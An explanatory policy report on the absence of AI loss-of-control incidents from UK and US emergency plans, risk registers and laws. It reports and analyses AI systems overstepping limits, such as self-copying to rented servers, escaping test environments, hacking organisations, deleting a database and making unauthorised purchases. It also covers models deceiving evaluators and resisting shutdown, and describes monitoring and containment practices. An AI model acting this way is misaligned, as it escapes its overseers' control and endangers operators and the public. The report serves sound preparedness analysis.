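# The absence of AI loss of control from government contingency plans

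## What AI loss of control means and how states plan for emergencies

AI loss of control occurs when one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised this worry in the early decades of computing. Security services took it up much later. In an October 2025 speech, Ken McCallum, the head of the British domestic intelligence service MI5, spoke of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library quoted the speech in a briefing for a parliamentary debate in January 2026. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some regard human extinction as a plausible outcome, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch a dangerous one in time.

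Governments plan for emergencies such as pandemics and national power failures. As of early December 2026, few of their published plans cover an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that nobody can easily stop.

### A model on rented computers

Suppose a company is testing an unreleased model. Over a weekend, the model copies its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves) to computers rented in another country. The copies run there without human help and ignore the company's instructions. Researchers call this autonomous replication.

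In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the successor to a review that 30 countries commissioned, judged that models could not yet do this reliably. They failed at steps such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies run on new customers. In one laboratory study, though, researchers presented a model with code and weights as its own, and it copied them to new servers. The report also came out before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into another company's systems.

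The company would probably be the first to notice the copies, if anyone did. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study that the British government commissioned from the research organisation RAND, found that detection relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. The firm renting out the computers might see only a new paying customer. Governments have few ways to look for the copies themselves. According to The Future Society, a policy organisation, no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, so officials would most likely hear of the escape from the company whose AI had escaped.

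It is less clear who would then take charge. In the United States, the security think tank CNAS (2025) concluded that the federal AI Action Plan left open questions about implementation and authorities. Another think tank, IFP, has recommended that the White House set clear roles for responding to AI systems that automate AI research. Britain has an AI Security Institute, which studies how models might evade control, and a Central AI Risk Function in its technology department, which coordinates work on reducing AI risks, but neither job is the same as running an emergency response. The computers are in a third country, whose officials may never have heard of the company.

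The legal position is weaker still. No US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold, and The Future Society points out that reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, reported in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The report also complained that safeguards rely on companies' voluntary commitments, according to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker's summary for a law firm. The House of Lords Library confirmed in January 2026 that the UK had no legislation specific to AI. New domestic powers would not be enough to deal with a loss of control, because they apply only within a state's borders. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) observes that a state facing a system entrenched around the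 world must either coordinate with other states or violate their sovereignty.

### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

Much official writing on AI emergencies concerns events other than loss of control, such as misuse, in which people deliberately cause harm with an AI system. For example, UK government ministers have written to business leaders about criminals who use AI to break into company networks, recommending the same precautions as against any other cyber attack. That advice makes sense because there is still an attacker whom the police can look for.

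A malfunction occurs when a system causes harm by failing to do its job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions they were asked. A hospital that finds its system giving such answers can stop them by switching the system off.

Neither remedy works on the model in the opening case, because it has no attacker behind it and switching off the original leaves the copies running. The model may also be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers or operators did not intend. A misaligned system might give false information, conceal what it does or resist shutdown. The Safety Report classifies loss of control under malfunctions. That is reasonable as a description of the cause, since usually nobody intended the harm, but it could mislead people planning a response, because engineers restoring a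 failed system do not normally have to deal with the system working around the repair.

The boundary with misuse is also blurred. Someone might instruct a model to spread and to defeat every attempt at shutdown, out of malice or a belief that AI systems ought to be free of human control. The Safety Report counts such instructions as one route to loss of control. The police would treat this as misuse and could arrest the suspect. But if the suspect cannot recall the copies either, the people trying to contain them still face the same task as if the model had acted unprompted.

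The Safety Report also sets aside passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that their oversight lapses without any system resisting it. This process has no clear start, so it is a poor fit for emergency planning. Gruetzemacher still includes part of it as "accidental loss of control", in which AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene and can drain a market or a power grid. An automatic cut-off could stop them.

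### What counts as an event

The Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside of anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. This definition includes cases where recovery is hard but possible, which the 2025 edition's phrase "no clear path to regaining control" had left uncertain.

In July 2025, Somani and colleagues at RAND defined loss of control as situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The definition applies whether or not people can regain control, so an escape reversed within hours can still qualify if it could have ended in catastrophe.

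At Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) prefer degrees. They went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. The authors then sorted events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm):

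- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and of the greatest possible severity, as in human extinction.

Only the bounded and strict degrees count as loss of control proper, and the threshold for them is about $1.4 billion of damage. This is an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyber attack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. Eight of the 12 scenarios were classified as bounded and four as strict.

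The $1 billion threshold is less firm than it seems. The same 2011 assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyber attacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues also used a single damage estimate per scenario for both severity and persistence, so their graph does not measure persistence separately, even though persistence distinguishes an uncontrolled system from an expensive accident. They acknowledge that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy and that none of their boundaries is exact.

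Applied to particular events, the definitions diverge:

| Event | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Somani and colleagues | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions | No: control is easy to regain | Doubtful: oversight failed, but catastrophe was remote | Deviation |
| A model copies itself abroad, and the host firm deletes every copy within two days | No: recovery was cheap | Probably yes | Deviation, if damage stays under $1.4 billion |
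| An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and recovery is slow | Yes | Yes | Bounded |

The deleted database is a real case. Stix and colleagues also describe one in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Both would count as loss of control under a literal reading of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant this, since the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant impact on the EU market. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is even broader and includes a system that merely "behaves contrary to its instruction". An emergency plan triggered by these definitions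 would be in use constantly, and officials would soon learn to ignore it.

A narrow definition has the opposite problem, because people find out late whether recovery is extremely costly or damage exceeds $1.4 billion. In the first hours after the model reaches the rented computers, nobody can say whether the event belongs in the middle row of the table or the bottom one. The Safety Report's definition is useful for deciding how large an emergency to prepare for, which is why Gruetzemacher adopts it, but it does not work as a trigger, meaning the evidence or event that puts a plan into effect. A failure of oversight is visible sooner, but Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response. The severity scale described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* of February 2026 comes closer to a usable trigger, because it grades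 an event by what responders can still do. At level 3, several warning signals may be converging but people can still intervene. At level 4, that ability may start to break down, and the system may already be working against safety mechanisms.

None of these definitions specifies what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) finds this omission throughout the literature and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it, and the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. The definition is therefore too broad for an emergency plan. The paper's point that control is relative to a person or group is more useful here. The company in the opening case has lost control of its model, but the host country's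 police may still have it because they could seize the computers. If a definition requires the system to be outside *anyone's* control, the emergency might not begin until the police fail.

Somani and colleagues recommended that governments agree with developers on a shared definition of loss of control. In February 2026 a member of the UK Parliament asked how the technology department defined the term and whether other departments used the same definition. On 5 March the minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the government's research but gave no definition (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

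### From risk register to activated plan

Governments write emergency plans late in a longer process. Britain is a useful example because its government publishes much of that process. It starts with the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document that identifies the most serious acute risks over the next two to five years, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). An acute risk is a sudden event that needs an emergency response, while a chronic risk builds up over a long time. The UK government publishes a version of the assessment as a risk register, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026).

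A lead government department owns each risk in the assessment. The energy department leads on a national power outage, and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, now co-leads on risks that would affect the whole system. The government's guidance, *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, sets out the lead department's duties. The department works out a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk excluding highly unlikely extremes, and estimates its likelihood and impact. Planners can then measure their arrangements against specifics, such as how many homes lose power and for how long. The department also makes sure that arrangements for response and recovery exist. A contingency plan records who acts, with what authority and resources, and in what order.

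Officials next rehearse the plan, which Britain does through its National Exercising Programme. Think tanks can run rehearsals too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Such an exercise can show what officials would want to know, but departments don't have to fix the weaknesses it exposes. Finally, when the trigger occurs, the lead department activates the plan.

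The UK's July 2026 National Risk Register added cyber attacks on water infrastructure, digital infrastructure and police systems, as well as a mass IT outage like the one caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

The UK government says that it plans, through the lead department, for every risk in the National Security Risk Assessment. That guarantee doesn't cover risks outside the assessment. No department has to write a worst-case scenario for them, so nobody works out how many specialists, what legal powers or which foreign contacts a response would need, and exercises have no plan to test. If such a risk occurs, officials must first decide who is responsible for it. In the case of the copied model, they would be deciding this while the copies were running.

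Work on the risk may continue elsewhere. In February 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the technology department's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios. The 2025 national register listed AI as a chronic risk, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. A department can use its register to direct research and keep experts in touch, but the published commitment to plan applies to the national assessment. That assessment is classified, and its public version cannot show whether it includes loss of control. The risk's absence from the public register is therefore weaker evidence of a planning gap than its absence from the assessment would be.

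Proposals to include loss of control in emergency planning go back at least to 2024, when *AI Emergency Preparedness* made it one of three scenarios for the US government. The paper borrowed from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare without knowing the exact form or timing of the threat. Opinion has since divided. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whose work Gruetzemacher summarises, hold that planning a response to loss of control is urgent. Others would wait for better evidence, much as the British government says it will legislate on AI where evidence shows serious gaps. A third group would build general capabilities that are useful in many emergencies. CNAS comes close to this position in calling for federal capacities in awareness, policymaking and incident response. Critics of securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that exceptional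 measures seem justified, warn that planning for loss of control invites secrecy and emergency powers.

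## What United States emergency plans and laws say about AI

As of early December 2026, only one published federal document directly addresses AI systems that escape their operators' control, and it is a set of voluntary practices for developers. The government's emergency plans are older and were written for other events, mostly cyber attacks and the damage that any disaster causes. Some of their wording could cover an escaped model, but usually only after the model had harmed someone. California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents, including some losses of control. How officials should respond to these reports is largely unsettled.

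Unpublished plans may exist. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the administration was developing secret safety measures with AI companies, while lawmakers called its strategy "ad-hoc". The published documents still show what state governments, companies and foreign officials can rely on.

### Plans for disasters and cyber attacks

The National Response Framework, whose fourth edition dates from October 2019, is the general guide to how federal, state and local authorities work together in a disaster. It follows an all-hazards approach, which means preparing for consequences that different kinds of emergencies share. It divides the response into support functions, each with a coordinating agency, such as the Department of Energy for restoring power. If an AI system shut down a regional grid, the energy function would apply just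 as it does after a hurricane. None of the functions covers stopping the AI system, and the agencies would have little to do if a model had copied itself but not yet damaged anything.

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan comes closer to covering AI loss of control. The 2016 version covers events on or through a computer network that endanger computers, networks or the information on them. That definition doesn't require a human attacker, so it would include a model breaking into a hospital's servers. It might not include a model that opened a cloud account and paid for it, because that wouldn't endanger anyone's computers.

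The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has tried to modernise the plan. It published a draft, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), and took public comments until 14 February 2025. No final version seems to have followed, since a later Newsweek article, Matthews's *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, still refers to the draft.

CISA describes the plan as a framework for four lines of effort. Under the first, asset response, CISA helps victims protect and restore their systems, and that work would be much the same whether the intruder was a person or a model. Threat response, in which the FBI leads the effort to identify and pursue whoever is behind an attack, fits less well, because with an escaped model the investigation would end at a company that may itself have reported the problem. The other two lines are intelligence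 support and the victim's own response. None of the four naturally covers tracking down copies of a model across several countries.

Another difficulty is the plan's severity scale, which runs from zero, for an unconfirmed or insignificant incident, to five, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. From level three, agencies normally treat an incident as significant and form a joint coordination group. Matthews explains that this level means officials expect a measurable impact on areas such as national security or the economy. Copies of a model running quietly on rented servers would probably rate zero or one. The scale works when damage is a fair guide to urgency, but a self-copying model may be easiest to stop before it has done any measurable damage.

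According to SecurityWeek, the draft commits CISA to writing further planning documents on issues too specific for the main plan. One of these could cover escaped AI systems.

### Guidance on attacks and failures

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published AI guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidelines divide the risks into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. The first two categories require an attacker, but the third is broad enough to include a misaligned system, so a water company whose AI controller began bypassing its staff could reasonably apply it. However, the company can only limit or disconnect its own equipment, and the guidelines offer no way to deal with copies of the AI on somebody else's computers.

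CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook of January 2025 explains how companies can voluntarily tell CISA about vulnerabilities in AI systems and attacks on them. It grew out of exercises with industry, including one in June 2024 that rehearsed how government and companies would coordinate after AI cybersecurity breaches (ExecutiveGov, 2024). A developer could use the same channel to warn that its model had broken into another firm, but it would be improvising with a procedure meant for reporting attacks.

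The AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further by calling for AI to become part of existing incident response. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work with industry on standards and response frameworks, and it called for changes to CISA's general incident-response playbooks to account for AI. The plan's stated concern is that systems may fail and disrupt critical services, which describes a malfunction. Officials revising the playbooks could have interpreted that concern more broadly, since nothing in the instructions excluded a system that resists repair.

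Much of the federal work that followed in 2026 concerned ordinary security. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order from June, set deadlines for cyber defence and for the secure deployment of the most advanced models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service's guide to the order, lists protecting national security systems and military networks as the first tasks, both due by 2 July. In May, CISA (2026) and agencies in four other countries issued advice for organisations adopting AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Australian Signals Directorate, a co-author, warned that misuse of agents could lead to lost productivity, service disruption, privacy breaches or cyber incidents.

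The government has more experience with AI misuse than with loss of control. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) concerns attackers who use AI agents to automate parts of a break-in. CISA had already responded to numerous such incidents in federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. It advised familiar defences, such as prompt software updates and stronger logins, because the agents make attacks faster without changing the techniques. These defences would also obstruct an agent that broke in without anyone having told it to, but they would not help find where it was running.

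### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA published the first federal document to address the problem directly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, throughout because President Trump ordered agencies in September to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The term doesn't imply that the systems are smarter than people.

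The practices followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes were possible, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

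The agencies' central term is an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls, whether those controls define the task or protect human oversight. If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden commands, the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed, so the definition leaves out most misuse. An agent could also cause a control incident without any cyber attack, for example by moving machinery or spending money without authorisation. The agencies distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its information is the target.

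This definition is broader than most researchers' definition of loss of control because it includes an agent that staff stop within a minute, and it has a lower tier for near-misses. It can therefore serve as an early trigger, as long as severity scores separate serious incidents from trivial ones. The agencies ask developers to devise criteria and scores, and list incident severity scores as an area for future work.

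Several practices bear on the model that copied itself to rented computers. Developers should:

- map and restrict the channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored
- limit agents' access to the internet, and send any traffic they need through a monitored gateway
- build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly
- expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses frequently
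- run drills, and open a channel through which outsiders can report incidents.

Johnson notes that the agencies also warn against relying solely on other AI systems as monitors, a criticism of current industry practice. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI to monitor their models in testing because there was too much data for people to review.

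Federal guidance now addresses self-copying, but it does not say how the government should respond. The ninth of the ten practices is to notify the government, and none of them tells an agency what to do with the notification. A developer that follows all ten can shut down agents on its own machines, but it has no authority over a server in another country and would need police or diplomats to act for it. The eighth practice asks developers to coordinate with affected parties, but Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

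### A task force without a response plan

The body most likely to fill that gap is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October. That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force agreed at its meeting to commission a report from the President's science advisers on three subjects, including "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

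The task force also oversees an accord that Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of safeguards: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. Under the accord, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. On 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals and gave the companies until the end of the month to hire outside auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

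These measures may well prevent incidents or reveal them sooner. They do less to settle who would run a response, a question that the choice of task force members has made harder. CISA helped write the October practices and leads the protection of victims under the cyber plan, but it is not on the task force. Experts quoted in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) fear that the group could therefore have trouble working with infrastructure operators. CISA had already lost many staff. An industry source cited in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said that the cuts, and uncertainty about the agency's future, had made it harder for companies to know whom to give threat intelligence to.

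In November the task force discussed AI-powered cyber attacks and how to get critical industries to report them. The law that supports the sharing of cyber information was due to expire the following month (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

### Laws that require reports

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that AI developers must report. But a report might come late, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to the unauthorised removal of model weights. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The weekend escape in the rented-computer case would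 injure nobody at first, so the company would have to report it at that stage only if the model had deceived its staff and they judged that the risk of catastrophe had risen.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they identify and respond to these incidents, so the response plan the law requires is the company's own. The state office collects reports and will publish anonymised summaries, but SB 53 does not give it a response team or the power to order a shutdown.

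New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline, giving large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to covering the rented-computer case than California's law does. It counted the escape of model weights, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, as safety incidents if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

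The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would involve the federal government before an incident. It has not become law. According to Stix and colleagues, the bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of adverse AI incidents, including loss of control. Developers would have to take part in the department's testing programme before deploying an advanced system. The bill defines loss of control to include systems that subvert "oversight or shutdown mechanisms" or alter their safety constraints without permission. The definition is broad because it also covers much milder misbehaviour. Planners could use the test results to decide which capabilities to prepare for, but the testing programme is separate from responding to an incident.

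| Document | Date | AI events covered | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Response Framework | 2019 | None specifically; consequences of any disaster | Could cover the damage, not the system causing it |
| National Cyber Incident Response Plan | 2016; draft update 2024 | Incidents that endanger computers or networks | Could cover a model that hacks; a model renting servers may fall outside |
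| Homeland Security guidelines | April 2024 | Attacks using AI, attacks on AI, failures of AI | Could fall under failures, within an operator's own systems |
| CISA AI playbook | January 2025 | Vulnerabilities in AI systems and attacks on them | Could carry a warning about an escape |
| AI Action Plan, incident response | July 2025 | Failures that disrupt critical services | Wording leaves room for it |
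| *Key Practices* | October 2026 | Uninstructed actions by AI agents | Covers it, including copied weights; voluntary, for developers |
| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | Critical safety incidents | Named; report required if it causes death or injury |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025 | Safety incidents | Covers some cases; report within 72 hours |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | September 2025 | Adverse AI incidents | Named; federal evaluation of its likelihood |

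### What outside assessments found

Independent researchers had identified most of these gaps before the escapes of summer 2026. In 2024, *AI Emergency Preparedness* noted that the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of the country's disaster readiness, did not include AI-related risk. The paper's loss-of-control scenario is set in a company that uses AI to speed up its own research. Evaluators find that the model is close to being able to deceive them and cannot tell whether it is already doing so. Some worried employees would make useful whistleblowers, but they don't know whom in government to call. Officials have heard of the danger but treat it as a lower priority than competition with China.

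Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations in the paper, and some now have a partial counterpart. They wanted the government to place inspectors inside AI companies, as it does at nuclear plants. Under the 2026 accord, the companies hire their own auditors. They also wanted regular drills of the government's crisis response systems, while the October practices recommend drills for developers. They proposed a hotline staffed by AI security experts, and Michael's reporting system could serve some of the same purpose. They also called for formal plans for particular scenarios, with set triggers for putting each into effect, but the federal government has published no equivalent.

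CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) reviewed federal readiness again four months after the AI Action Plan. It found that technical expertise was concentrated in a few companies, and judged that voluntary information sharing would probably not be enough as those companies had more to lose from transparency. Its proposals for incident response include joint exercises, a procedure for learning from each incident, and talks with other countries, including adversaries, on real-time response. CNAS also recommends contingency planning for AI scenarios to help policymakers act faster. That aim is narrower than an operational plan for containing an escaped system, and the government could achieve it without deciding who would contact a foreign cloud company.

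The Future Society says that governments have playbooks for cyber attacks on infrastructure, and verification regimes and communication channels for nuclear threats, but that for AI "almost none of this exists". Since October 2026 that has been a little overstated, because developers now have a playbook of sorts. Its narrower criticism, that no federal plan applies when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, remains more accurate. A company might discover in testing that its model can copy itself and defeat every monitor, even though it has not yet done so. The October practices would help the company prepare, but no published plan calls for an agency to act on the discovery.

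To avoid the confusion over who is in charge, CNAS had suggested making the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards the lead agency for AI risks across government. A year later, that centre co-wrote the October practices with two others, and the Director of National Intelligence was chairing the task force.

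## How national risk registers classify advanced AI

The British government classes artificial intelligence as a chronic risk rather than an acute one. Its public risk documents mostly describe AI as something that criminals misuse or that makes other emergencies worse. Officials have included loss-of-control scenarios in an AI risk register, but the technology department has not published it. The classification matters because British departments base their emergency plans on the assessment of acute risks.

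### AI in the 2026 register

The National Risk Register of 14 July 2026 contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), published with it, lists "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence", climate change and antimicrobial resistance as examples of chronic risks. It also explains how AI affects the acute risks. For instance, AI can automate the launch of a cyber attack, which makes attacks faster and lets less skilled people carry them out.

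Some entries would cover damage that an uncontrolled AI system might do. For example, a system that disabled a water company's pumps would cut off households' water just as a human intruder would, and the 2026 edition raised the impact score for a loss of drinking water to the maximum. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new risks, but none of those it described involves an AI system that nobody can stop.

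Darren Jones, the minister who presented the register to Parliament, told members that AI brings threats "if it is weaponised by criminals against us", the UK Defence Journal reported. That describes misuse. The 2023 edition used wider language, describing the implications of AI as "spanning chronic and acute", according to Tech Monitor, but its examples were harmful misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness, neither of which resembles a model escaping human control.

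### How an acute risk gets its score

The register places each acute risk on a grid with five levels of impact and five of likelihood. Impact runs from minor to catastrophic. Assessors consider seven kinds of harm (to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment), and the most severe consequences drive the score. The likelihood bands are:

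- 1: below 0.2%
- 2: 0.2% to 1%
- 3: 1% to 5%
- 4: 5% to 25%
- 5: above 25%.

The lead department for the risk makes these estimates for its reasonable worst-case scenario, and an independently chaired panel of outside experts then challenges them. The estimates can be specific even when the cause is unknown. The entry for a future pandemic is based on "disease X", a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. In the scenario, up to half the population develops symptoms, and the government rates its likelihood at 5% to 25% and its impact as catastrophic.

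A department writing a similar entry for loss of control would first have to choose which moment to score. In the rented-computer case, the copies harm nobody during the first weekend, so the impact score would be close to zero. A more useful scenario would begin later, perhaps when an AI system has locked administrators out of hospitals and ports. If officials excluded human extinction as a highly unlikely extreme, the entry would describe something like what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, which people can still contain.

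Likelihood would be harder to estimate, partly because the register assesses the chance of a non-malicious event over five years but a malicious one over two, since malicious threats can change much more quickly. The UK government's progress report on its resilience plan describes non-malicious risks as accidents or natural hazards and malicious ones as coming from "malign actors who seek to do us harm". A misaligned system fits neither description well, because its developers intended no harm but it may resist them much as an attacker would.

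The choice can change the score. If an event has the same chance *p* every year, its chance of happening at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The yearly chances in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the real risk:

| Yearly chance | Over five years (non-malicious) | Over two years (malicious) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5%, band 2 | just under 0.2%, band 1 |
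| 0.15% | 0.75%, band 2 | 0.3%, band 2 |
| 0.3% | 1.5%, band 3 | 0.6%, band 2 |
| 2% | 9.6%, band 4 | 4%, band 3 |

In three of the four rows (all but the second), the same event drops one band when officials call it malicious.

A constant yearly chance is also a doubtful assumption for a technology that is improving quickly. Suppose the chance is 0.05% in the first year and doubles every year after that. The total is about 1.5% over five years, which is band 3, but 0.15% over the first two years, which is band 1. The government's reason for the short horizon, that some threats change fast, applies to AI whether or not anyone counts a misaligned system as malicious. But a two-year window leaves out most of a growing risk during the years when a department could be hiring specialists and seeking legal powers. Later editions would show the increase, but departments would then have less time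 to prepare.

The chronic label avoids these difficulties, because the government does not put chronic risks on the grid at all.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK government covers chronic risks in a separate publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed its method because they judged that estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic, enduring problems. They selected 26 risks, reviewed the evidence on each, held workshops about possible futures, and mapped how the risks affect one another and the acute risks in the register.

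The AI chapter concentrates on the most capable general-purpose models. It covers:

- biased or harmful outputs, and attackers who corrupt training data
- misuse for disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks and images of child sexual abuse
- automation of jobs, with lower income tax revenue as a result
- privacy, copyright, inequality and energy use.

For the longer term, the chapter discusses how many jobs AI might displace and whether an arms race between countries would make it harder to agree on controlling misuse. A diagram connects AI to two acute risks in which people use it as a tool: cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

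The chapter contains no loss-of-control scenario and no mention that a model might copy itself or resist being switched off. It comes closest in its opening definition, which includes AI advances "outpacing safety measures" among the challenges, and in its list of mitigations, which mentions the AI Security Institute's testing of advanced systems.

The analysis's date partly explains this, since it came out a year before the escapes of summer 2026. The government presents it as a snapshot and has promised a new edition before the end of the current Parliament. But the subject was already well known in 2025. The head of MI5 raised it publicly three months after the analysis appeared, though he said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", according to the House of Lords Library.

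Organisations could use the analysis to plan for a loss of control over AI themselves. It recommends a workshop in which staff pick several chronic risks, write short scenarios about how they might combine, and trace the effects over up to 20 years. In its example, ransomware designed by AI coincides with a shortage of cyber security workers. A hospital trust could as easily write a scenario about an AI system that its staff cannot shut down. However, the workshop would end with the trust choosing its own priorities, and the trust would still not know which government department to contact.

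### The technology department's AI register

The existing loss-of-control scenarios belong to a separate government register of AI risks, kept by the Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts that the technology department set up in autumn 2023. Early in 2024 ministers promised to start publishing the register that spring, but it remains unpublished. When an MP asked how many risks it contained, the department gave no number and repeated the promise, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that reproduces parliamentary questions. In September 2024 the new government was asked whether it planned to introduce an AI risk register, although one had existed for about a year (Parallel Parliament has the minister's reply).

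Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, mentioned its loss-of-control scenarios on 25 February 2026 when answering Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP who had asked whether the next National Risk Register would include such scenarios. Jarvis neither promised this nor ruled it out, saying the government kept all the register's risks under review (Parallel Parliament).

So the government has considered the possibility, but outsiders cannot tell how developed its scenarios are. They might specify the scale of the harm and the department that would respond, as an entry in the national assessment must, or they might be a few lines in a long list.

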